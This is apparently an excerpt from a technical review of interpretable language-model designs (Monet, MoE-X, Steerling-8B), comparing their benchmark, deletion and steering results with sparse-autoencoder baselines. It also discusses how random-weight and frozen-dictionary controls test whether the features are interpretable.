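Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼσ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each expert has 16 neurons and about 65,500 weights. Storing every expert separately would take 17 billion weights per layer, but the shared parts they are built from take only 34 million. The 512 first layers have 16 neurons each, or 8,192 in total, which is four times the width of the residual stream and about the size of an ordinary MLP. Monet therefore has not many more neurons than a dense model of its size, but can combine them in far more ways.

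The router chooses from the two sets separately and multiplies the weights. Suppose it gives first layers 1 and 2 weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and second layers 3 and 4 weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Four experts are then active:

| | Second layer 3 | Second layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer 1 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| First layer 2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

It cannot activate only (1, 3) and (2, 4). Each layer of this model has eight routing heads that choose independently, which loosens the restriction but does not remove it.

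Multiplying the weights also allows a faster order of calculation. Leaving out the constants, the layer computes

Σⱼ Vⱼ Σₕ g²ₕⱼ [Σᵢ g¹ₕᵢ σ(Uᵢx)]

where h is the routing head and g¹ and g² are the weights for the two sets. The software evaluates all 512 first layers and multiplies the unchosen ones by zero, so the sparsity saves no computation here. The bracket contains just 16 numbers per head, so only 128 numbers pass from the first layers to the second.

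In the vertical decomposition, each part supplies half of an expert's neurons and half of its output:

first half of output = V¹¹ᵢσ(U¹ᵢx) + V¹²ᵢσ(U²ⱼx)

second half of output = V²¹ⱼσ(U¹ᵢx) + V²²ⱼσ(U²ⱼx)

This uses the same number of weights, but V¹¹ᵢ and V²²ⱼ each take input from neurons in their own part, so some of the signal avoids the 128-number restriction. That may be why the vertical version scores better.

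### Losses for even and concentrated routing

The full objective is

L = L_next + λL_unif + λL_amb

with λ = 0.001. The uniformity loss L_unif encourages even use of the parts. It is the average of −ln g over all the parts in a set, which is lowest when every part has the same probability. With two parts, it is 0.69 if the router splits its weight equally and 1.20 if it splits it 0.9 to 0.1.

The ambiguity loss L_amb encourages concentrated routing for each token. It is 1 minus the largest weight, averaged over heads and both sets, so weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.3. Park and colleagues want the router to use all the parts across many tokens but to favour a few on any one token. A threshold on the router's scores, rather than either loss, switches experts off, and it uses running statistics to avoid sorting the scores.

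With 512 parts, the uniformity loss can't go below ln 512, or 6.24. It reached 6.28 with the auxiliary losses and 6.43 without them, so use was already fairly even. The ambiguity loss fell from 0.61 to 0.50, so the strongest part in a set still received only about half the weight. Making λ five times larger reduced the ambiguity loss to 0.26 but lowered average benchmark accuracy from 51.0 to 50.2 per cent. Park and colleagues did not measure whether this more concentrated routing makes the experts easier to interpret.

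### Benchmark scores

Park and colleagues trained Monet at three sizes on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They also trained dense models with the Llama architecture on the same data. The table gives each model's average percentage accuracy on eight benchmarks, with zero and with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Parameters (dense / Monet) | Examples | Dense | Monet, vertical | Monet, horizontal |
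|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | 0 | 46.3 | 45.3 | 44.6 |
| 770M / 850M | 5 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 46.6 |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | 0 | 48.4 | 47.8 | 46.3 |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | 5 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 48.7 |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | 0 | 52.0 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | 5 | 56.7 | 55.0 | 53.5 |

The dense model has the highest average in every row, although it is slightly smaller. The vertical version trails it by 0.6 to 1.7 points. For comparison, increasing the dense model from 770 million to 1.3 billion parameters added 2.1 points with no examples in the prompt. Park and colleagues call Monet competitive, which seems fair for the vertical version. However, they report no next-token losses, so it is unknown how many nats of loss Monet's interpretable design adds.

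The middle-sized Monet needs about 8 per cent more computation per token than its dense counterpart, a small overhead compared with the ParityTransformer's. It would need 29 per cent more if every layer had its own routing, but Monet reuses each routing decision for four layers.

Park and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 2 2B with post-hoc SAEs of 65,000 features each. Its average score fell from 57.1 to 47.3 per cent with SAEs on the MLP outputs and to 33.7 per cent with SAEs on the residual stream. The losses are so large that the researchers probably applied SAEs to many layers at once. They used no low-rank adapters to repair the compounding errors, so the SAEs are a weak baseline for an architecture trained from scratch.

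### Deleting knowledge by subject

If each expert holds one kind of knowledge, deleting the experts for a subject should harm the model's performance on that subject and little else. Park and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose questions they sorted into 14 subjects. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other. About a third of the experts met this threshold.

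The researchers used other methods on the comparison models. In OLMoE, a conventional mixture of experts, no expert met the rule, so they deleted the most active one for each subject. They suppressed neurons in the dense model and SAE features in Gemma. The table gives the average change over the 14 subjects, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in the targeted subject | Change in the other subjects |
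|---|---|---|
| Monet, 1.4B | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| OLMoE | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Dense, 1.3B | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B with SAEs | −4.2 | −4.0 |

Monet's deletions were the most selective, but Gemma's results are misleading because inserting the SAEs lowered its scores by 3.9 points before the researchers suppressed any features. Suppressing them lowered the score on the targeted subject by only about 0.3 points more. The experiment therefore shows that the SAEs reconstructed badly and that suppressing these particular features had little effect, but not that SAE features mix subjects together.

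Monet's MMLU scores also show little knowledge to remove, since guessing would score about 25 per cent. Chemistry fell from 29.6 to 24.1, so the model may have lost all the chemistry that the test could detect. Mathematics fell from 25.3 to 22.2, which can hardly reflect lost knowledge because it started at about the level of guessing. The 4.1-point drop in engineering amounts to six questions out of 145.

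A version trained on code gives clearer results. Park and colleagues gave it 200 attempts at each programming problem and estimated how often at least one of 100 attempts would pass. Deleting the Python experts reduced the Python rate from 31.6 to 1.1 per cent, and deleting the PHP experts reduced the PHP rate from 28.2 to 1.6 per cent. The JavaScript rate fell only from 30.4 to 21.3 per cent, although they deleted the most experts for that language. In each case, the average for the other five languages fell by less than 2 percentage points.

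In the published examples, the edited model was asked to finish a Python function and wrote a shell script in one case and C-style code in another. It may have stopped choosing Python without losing the ability to solve the problem. This difference may not matter to someone who wants to control the model's output, but it matters for a claim that the experts contain the knowledge.

### Deleting toxic experts

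To reduce toxic output, Park and colleagues deleted experts whose routing scores correlated with the text's toxicity. They tested the edited model on 1,200 difficult prompts, with 25 continuations each. The last column below gives average accuracy on the eight benchmarks.

| Experts deleted (%) | Toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation (%) | Benchmark accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6 | 47.8 |
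| 4.1 | 76.8 | 47.8 |
| 14.4 | 56.4 | 46.7 |

A moderate reduction did not lower benchmark scores, but even after the heaviest deletion, more than half of these prompts still produced something toxic. On ToxiGen, a second test, deleting 5.4 per cent of the experts lowered the average hate score from 0.64 to 0.50 and reduced benchmark accuracy by half a point.

The selection method is also imprecise. Three of its four published examples are experts for "idiot", "damn" and censored swear words, but the fourth responds to diseases and infections, and its correlation with toxicity is about as high as the others'. Deleting it would remove something useful, yet scores on the eight benchmarks might barely change.

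### Whether the experts have one meaning

Park and colleagues call their experts monosemantic, meaning that each responds to a single concept. The deletion tests measure a weaker property, which is whether a group of experts is specific to a subject. A group of thousands can be specific to biology even if many of its experts respond to several unrelated things.

The evidence about single experts consists of examples. One expert is most active on US states and another on chemical formulas. One responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and a different one to "Bay" in "Bayesian", so routing depends on more than spelling. But an expert listed under biology responds to pieces of "tortoiseshell", "tortilla", "tortured", "couture" and "agriculture", as well as to "species". It seems to respond to both a letter pattern and a subject.

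Park and colleagues also had a chat version of Monet describe its own experts. It described an expert for cartilage as a thin protective membrane, which is close but wrong. They say they have shown these explanations "only qualitatively" and leave a quantitative test of automated interpretability for later. An automated interpretability score for randomly chosen experts, like the one for the Sparse Transformer's neurons, would be a direct test.

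*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) scored a version of Monet, using models that predict chess moves. Chess is convenient because the position on the board supplies known concepts. Coverage measures how well the best single feature detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the features together recover the board. MoE-X is the paper's own design, and Switch is a standard mixture of experts.

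| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Switch | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Both versions of Monet predict chess moves about as well as the dense models, but they score below the GELU model on both interpretability measures. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the paired routing, because experts that share parts cannot act independently. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They also scored neuron activations multiplied by routing weights, whereas Park and colleagues make their claim about the routing scores themselves, so the result is stronger evidence against the interpretability of Monet's neurons than of its experts.

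*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports more favourable results for ordinary expert models. It uses probes, small classifiers that take the activations of k neurons and predict whether a concept is present. In the OLMo models, a single neuron inside an expert was often nearly enough, while probes on dense models needed more. The paper interprets this as a sign of less superposition. However, searching through more neurons also makes it more likely that a good one will be found, and finding a neuron for each chosen concept does not show what the remaining neurons do.

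This does not contradict what Park and colleagues found in OLMoE, because an expert can be used for every subject while some of its neurons are specific to one. In a conventional mixture of experts, neurons may be a better unit to interpret than experts.

### Sparser neurons inside fewer experts

Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X on that assumption. It has only eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. They treat the layer as one wide MLP, in which each neuron's activation is multiplied by its expert's routing weight and neurons in unused experts are zero. Activations inside an active expert still need to be sparse, so each expert uses ReLU instead of GELU, which rarely outputs exactly zero. In the chess model, this lowered the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

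The router then favours experts that it expects to have few active neurons. It assumes that the weights reading each input are roughly normally distributed, so it can estimate the mean μ and standard deviation s of an expert's inputs to its ReLUs without computing them all. The expected number of active neurons is

DΦ(μ/s)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. With D = 2,048, an expert with μ/s = −1 should have about 325 active neurons, and one with μ/s = 0 should have 1,024. The router prefers the first. Its gradients also reach the expert's weights, so training an expert to win more tokens makes it sparser. This gives the next-token loss a way to encourage sparsity without a separate L1 penalty, although training still includes a small loss for balancing the experts.

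Most of MoE-X's gain over Switch comes from ReLU, which alone raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829. The new router added only 0.011 more. Coverage barely changed. ReLU made the dense model slightly worse on both measures, so sparsity does not improve these scores in every architecture. The chess version of MoE-X was fine-tuned from a trained dense model.

For text, Yang and colleagues pretrained models on a 10-billion-token set of web pages. On OpenWebText, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for Switch and 22.8 for GPT-2 small. Its loss was 0.06 nats higher than Switch's and 0.16 nats lower than GPT-2's. At the medium size, its loss was 0.04 nats lower than Switch's. The sparse neurons therefore did little harm to performance relative to an ordinary mixture of experts. The comparison with GPT-2 is less even, because the small MoE-X uses 180 million parameters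 per token and GPT-2 small has 124 million.

Inserting an SAE into GPT-2 small raised its loss by 0.33 nats. In an automated interpretability test of 1,000 random features, the small MoE-X roughly matched that SAE and the medium MoE-X scored higher. Because the SAE came from GPT-2 small, the medium model's result doesn't separate the benefit of the architecture from that of size.

### A concept layer at 8 billion parameters

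*Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces the largest model here, built by Guide Labs, a company that makes interpretable models. Most of the model's dictionary entries have no labels, but Guide Labs chose names for about 33,000 of them before training. Steerling is also a diffusion model that generates text in blocks. It learns to fill in masked tokens, so its main loss is the cross-entropy on those tokens instead of the next-token loss.

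A technical report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains the concept layer, which sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts. The second, û, is the same kind of sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns during training. The last part is the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û. Small networks compute each concept's weight from h, using a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1. Unlike TopK, these equations don't force most of the weights to zero.

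Because the output layer is linear, a token's score is exactly the sum of three contributions, one each from k̂, û and ε. For example, if h = (3, 4), k̂ = (2, 1), û = (0.5, 2.5), ε = (0.5, 0.5) and the token's output vector is (1, 1), the contributions are 3, 3 and 1, which add up to the original score of 7. A user who changes a concept's weight while holding the residual fixed can therefore calculate how much the score will change.

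When the whole residual ε is present, the sum equals h however poor the concepts are. Training randomly drops parts of ε to stop the model from relying on it. Without this dropout, changes in ε would cancel any changes to k̂ and û, and the prediction loss would give the concept vectors no gradient unless the code treated ε as a constant. Steerling therefore falls between a side loss and a spliced bottleneck.

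The training objective adds interpretability losses to the masked-token loss. One of them trains the named concepts on labels for chunks of text. Each label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in the chunk, and the model has to learn which tokens express it. An annotator model with about 0.6 billion parameters labelled roughly 1.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the labelling took about 3 per cent as much compute as training Steerling, not counting building the list of concepts.

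Guide Labs reports that the concepts supply over 84 per cent of the contribution to token scores on held-out text, and that removing the residual only slightly changes results on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the output uses the concept layer. But the 84 per cent includes named and unnamed concepts, so it is not the share that people can read from labels. Contributions can also be negative, so any percentage depends on how one counts contributions that cancel each other.

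The unnamed concepts most resemble an ordinary SAE's features, since no labels determine their meaning. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples including British spelling, typing errors and "you" in six languages. The company selected these examples itself, as Monet's developers did theirs.

A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* compares the design to an SAE before the output layer and questions whether the labelled concepts cause the model's decisions. The exact sum answers part of this objection, because changing a concept changes the output. But a concept labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender, an example Guide Labs themselves give. The transformer layers that determine which concepts activate are also as opaque as usual.

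Human raters gave the company's concept names an average of 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted characteristic words from the data, compared with 3.50 for names that other people wrote. These ratings support the list of names but do not test whether the model's concept vectors represent the named concepts.

Guide Labs say that the concept layer holds 4 per cent of the model's parameters and adds a small penalty that stays fixed as the model scales. They base the penalty claim on smaller models trained with and without the layer over three orders of magnitude of compute. Steerling-8B, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that used roughly 2 to 16 times the compute. Those models differ in data and training method, so this comparison cannot isolate the concepts' effect on performance. Guide Labs released the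 weights and the code for running the model but not the training code, so outsiders can test its concepts but cannot easily train a matching 8-billion-parameter model without them.

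## How to test whether jointly trained features are interpretable

A post-hoc SAE reconstructs activations it cannot change. In joint training the model can change them, so reconstruction error, L0 and splice loss increase can all improve without the features becoming easier to understand. The model can shrink its activations, merge several concepts into one feature, or adapt to the quirks of the particular autoencoder it trains with.

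### How merging can improve the scores

Suppose a model represents four concepts, A, B, C and D, as perpendicular directions at strength 1, and the dictionary has four vectors. A and B are unrelated and almost never occur on the same token (A could be French text and B chemical formulas). C and D often occur together. Tokens with only A, only B, only C, only D, and both C and D each make up 10 per cent of the text. With one dictionary vector per concept, the reconstruction is exact and L0 is 0.6, because tokens with both C and D need two active features and the other four kinds need one each.

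Suppose the model moves B onto A's direction, at strength 0.5. One dictionary vector can then serve both A and B, which frees another to represent C and D together. The reconstruction is still exact, but L0 falls to 0.5, and the average sum of the coefficients, which the L1 penalty multiplies, falls from 0.6 to 0.49. The next-token loss need not rise, because later layers can distinguish A from B by strength and could also recognise a rare token that has both, at strength 1.5. The splice loss doesn't rise either, because the reconstruction preserves the strengths.

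If a post-hoc SAE on the original model used a single vector halfway between concepts A and B to represent both, it would leave a squared error of 0.5 on every token with either concept. Joint training lets the model remove that error by moving the representations of A and B together.

The automated interpretability score can also fail to reveal the merger. A description based on the strongest activations would mention only A. The Sparse Transformer's test samples active passages in proportion to activation strength and adds an equal number of inactive ones. In a test like this, about two-thirds of the active passages would contain A. A judge who knew only about A would classify those passages and all the inactive ones correctly, for a score of about 0.83, not far below the average for the Sparse Transformer's neurons.

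Testing weak activations separately would reveal the problem. If all the active passages contained B, the same judge would call them all inactive and score 0.5, no better than guessing.

### What a fresh SAE can rule out

Training a fresh SAE on the model can rule out the possibility that the model adapted only to its original autoencoder. In *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, fresh SAEs mostly did better than SAEs trained on ordinary models, so the model itself had changed. But this test cannot detect merging, because in the example above, a fresh SAE would find the direction that A and B share and score just as well as the original.

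A bad result is harder to interpret, because the fresh SAE may miss features that are there. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov and colleagues) tested a TopK SAE and three other designs on synthetic data with 3,200 equally common features. The TopK SAE recovered nearly all of the features. The other three, given the correct dictionary size and L0, explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

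On activations from a real model, TopK SAEs with random parts came close to fully trained ones, as did SAEs of other designs. The SAE that failed to recover the Sparse Transformer's dictionary was also a TopK SAE. A fresh-SAE test is therefore more convincing if it includes several designs, not just TopK, and several random seeds.

The test also needs an ordinary model for comparison. Mack and colleagues did not compare the SAEs from their document-retrieval experiment with SAEs on a matching dense model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bottlenecks made the ParityTransformer's activations easier to decompose.

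### Untrained models as a baseline

A high interpretability score is evidence of learning only if an untrained system scores lower. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained embeddings and randomised the other weights, and a third used the weights from before the first training step.

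The experiment also included a control that should fail. It kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so no feature could follow a particular word.

For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features. Given passages with some tokens marked, it then judged whether those tokens fitted the description. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

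A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so these scores must have another explanation. A plausible one is that information about each token survives as it passes through the random layers, so an SAE can find features for single words. Descriptions of such features, like "active on the word river", are easy to test. Heap and colleagues also found in small simulations that a random network can make its inputs easier to represent sparsely, but they leave open how much this contributes to the scores.

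They then measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over four has an entropy of 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. This separates the two better than the interpretability score does, but high entropy alone doesn't mean that a feature is abstract. The noise control had high entropy as well.

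Earlier work found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one by interpretability scores, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues note that the gap in their own results was also wider for small models, and that chess may differ from language because useful chess concepts need not be rare. They claim only that the average score fails to show anything more that SAEs may find in trained models.

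For a jointly trained model, the matching baseline would be the same architecture with random weights, plus a dictionary trained on its activations if the dictionary is separate. Mack and colleagues cite this study as a reason to distrust post-hoc SAEs, but they do not report a random baseline for their own features. They argue that the ParityTransformer avoids the problem because its MLPs can act only on what is in the sparse code. That is also true of an untrained ParityTransformer, so it is not evidence that the features mean anything.

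### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the SAE instead of the model. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary vectors stay at random values and only the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's directions stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the dictionary. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, each dictionary vector can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

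The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Sparse probing uses the best one or five features for each concept, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing is the RAVEL score.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
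| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs. In their summary, the baselines score 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, while the trained SAE scores 0.72 on both. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, the tests could have missed small differences in the remaining comparisons.

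The trained SAEs therefore usually have a real but often small advantage. A probing score of 0.72 is much less impressive when a dictionary of random vectors scores 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary's size alone can raise its score, because some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. Their trained SAE's probing score had a standard deviation of 0.026 between seeds, so the ParityTransformer's probing lead of 0.016 over a TopK SAE could easily be noise.

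The soft-frozen vectors are also less random than their name suggests. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that value, whereas two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has practically no chance of falling fully within a vector's permitted range, but partial alignment may be enough to make a feature useful. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting value to 0.95, which limits the perpendicular similarity to 0.31, the probing score fell only to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681. Partial alignment therefore explains some of the baseline's success, but probably not most of it.

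Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines train the encoder in full, so the frozen encoder is the stricter test of these two scores. It did worse, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7 for interpretability, while the soft-frozen features scored almost as high on average as fully trained ones. So a fixed dictionary, like the ParityTransformer's, doesn't make features meaningless, because the model can still learn when to activate each one.

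Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new design and comparing them with it on each measure separately. The equivalent for joint training would be a second run with the dictionary vectors frozen at random values. If its features scored as well as those from the original run, learning the dictionary would have added nothing measurable by those scores.

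### Whether the model uses a feature

Editing a feature can show whether the model uses it. If switching the feature off or making it stronger doesn't change the model's behaviour, the feature may play no part in the computation, even if it describes the data well. But an edit that does change behaviour doesn't show that the feature has only one meaning, and edits need random baselines too.

RAVEL, for example, trains a mask that selects which feature values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan. The model's answer for the country should change, but its answer for the language should still be French. Because the mask can select many features at once, it can succeed even if no single feature represents the country. This may be how the soft-frozen SAE did as well as the trained one.

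The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.51 and the random baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. None of the edits had much effect, so we can learn little about the baselines from how closely they match the trained SAEs.

The greedy search that Mack and colleagues used to choose edits has a similar limit, because it doesn't use feature descriptions. Needing few edits shows that the code is compact and affects the output, but not that a person could have chosen the same edits. To test this, someone would have to choose features from their descriptions alone and predict each edit's effect before making it.

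Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, came closer to testing this link. They trained 90 post-hoc SAEs on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE they calculated an average interpretability score and a steering score for 100 features. For the steering score, they strengthened a feature while the model answered an instruction. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the feature's concept, adherence to the instruction and fluency. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any of them is low.

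Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every possible pair of SAEs, was 0.298 between interpretability and steering scores. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 of about 50, but it was not reliably different from zero at L0 values of 160 and above.

Most features barely steer at all, so Wang and colleagues then selected the ones that, when strengthened, most changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens. Confidence here comes from

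C = −(1/k) Σ ln pⱼ, over the k most likely tokens

This selection at least doubled the average steering score for each of the three language models, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. An SAE's percentage gain from the selection was almost uncorrelated with its interpretability score (the correlation was −0.069, and its 95 per cent confidence interval included zero).

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the features that steer best. The evidence for this is weaker than for the first correlation, because a percentage gain tends to be larger for SAEs that started with low steering scores, and it does not show how well interpretability predicts steering after the selection. All the correlations also compare averages for whole SAEs, so they do not show whether the clearer features within one SAE steer better. Still, a correlation of about 0.3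 is too weak for an interpretability score to replace an editing test.

### The tests applied to each case

The table shows the tests that researchers ran on five of the models or methods described so far. Only SAE regularisation and codebook features train a separate dictionary together with the model.

| Case | Fresh SAE | Comparison for the feature scores | Edits | What conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
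| SAE regularisation | Better than on ordinary models at most layers | No interpretability scores | None | Sparser, more accurate codes, but no test of their meaning |
| Codebook features | None after removing the codebooks | Best-matching neurons | Swapping state codes changed the predicted states, and topic codes steered the text | Codes controlled the output, but many in the larger model looked uninterpretable |
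| ParityTransformer | Used only to retrieve documents | Post-hoc SAEs on a dense model | Needed fewer edits than post-hoc SAEs | Better editing results, but a lower interpretability score |
| Sparse Transformer | Learned mostly different vectors from the layer's own | Dense models with the same loss or the same width | About a dozen neurons could reproduce a prediction | Readable neurons that a fresh SAE mostly missed |
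| Monet | Not needed to show a change, since the experts are part of the model | Dense and other expert models, on chess | Deleting a subject's experts mostly spared other subjects | Selective deletion, but its neurons scored below a dense model's on chess |

The conflict in the Sparse Transformer's row is stronger evidence against the fresh SAE than against the model. Korznikov and colleagues inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons and found a recognisable concept for each, so the SAE seems to have missed features that people can interpret. The ParityTransformer's conflict has a different explanation, which is that the interpretability score concerns when a feature is active, while the editing test concerns the effect of changing it.

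### Why a causal feature can be hard to describe

Mack and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "feature": a direction that an SAE finds, a component on which later computation depends, and a property of the data that a person would name, such as being a noun. The ParityTransformer's design guarantees that its features are inputs to the MLPs' computation. Experiments are needed to test whether they also match properties that people would name.

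Even the causal guarantee does not establish how much a feature matters for a particular behaviour. In the pronoun task, Mack and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP with its output for the other prompt. At the layer they chose in the ParityTransformer, this moved the prediction only 15 per cent of the way to the other pronoun. In the dense model, the same replacement at layer 1 moved it 94 per cent. All of the ParityTransformer's MLP features at that layer are causal inputs, but they feed a component with little influence on this prediction.

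A feature can also have a large causal effect and still have no short description. Suppose a model has to represent six unrelated concepts with four features and always activates two. There are six possible pairs, so each concept can have its own, and each feature belongs to three concepts. Switching off any feature disrupts three concepts, so all four features are clearly causal, but a description of any one would have to list three unrelated concepts. The next-token loss does not penalise this code if later layers can decode the pairs.

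Six features, with one active at a time, would be easier to understand and would lower L0 from 2 to 1. Joint training may still produce the pairs if the dictionary is too small, or if the number of active features is fixed and using another one adds no penalty. The codebook models and the ParityTransformer both fix that number.

Some features may be easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. In the Sparse Transformer, several neurons in later layers raise the probability of "eat". A description of the passages that activate such a neuron could be long and vague, but one word is enough to describe its effect on the output. Automated interpretability scores usually test only descriptions of what activates a neuron, so they can be too low for these neurons.

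A researcher could look for paired codes by describing and scoring pairs of features instead of single features. Four features form only six pairs, but the 32,768 features in the ParityTransformer's two-level dictionary form about 537 million.
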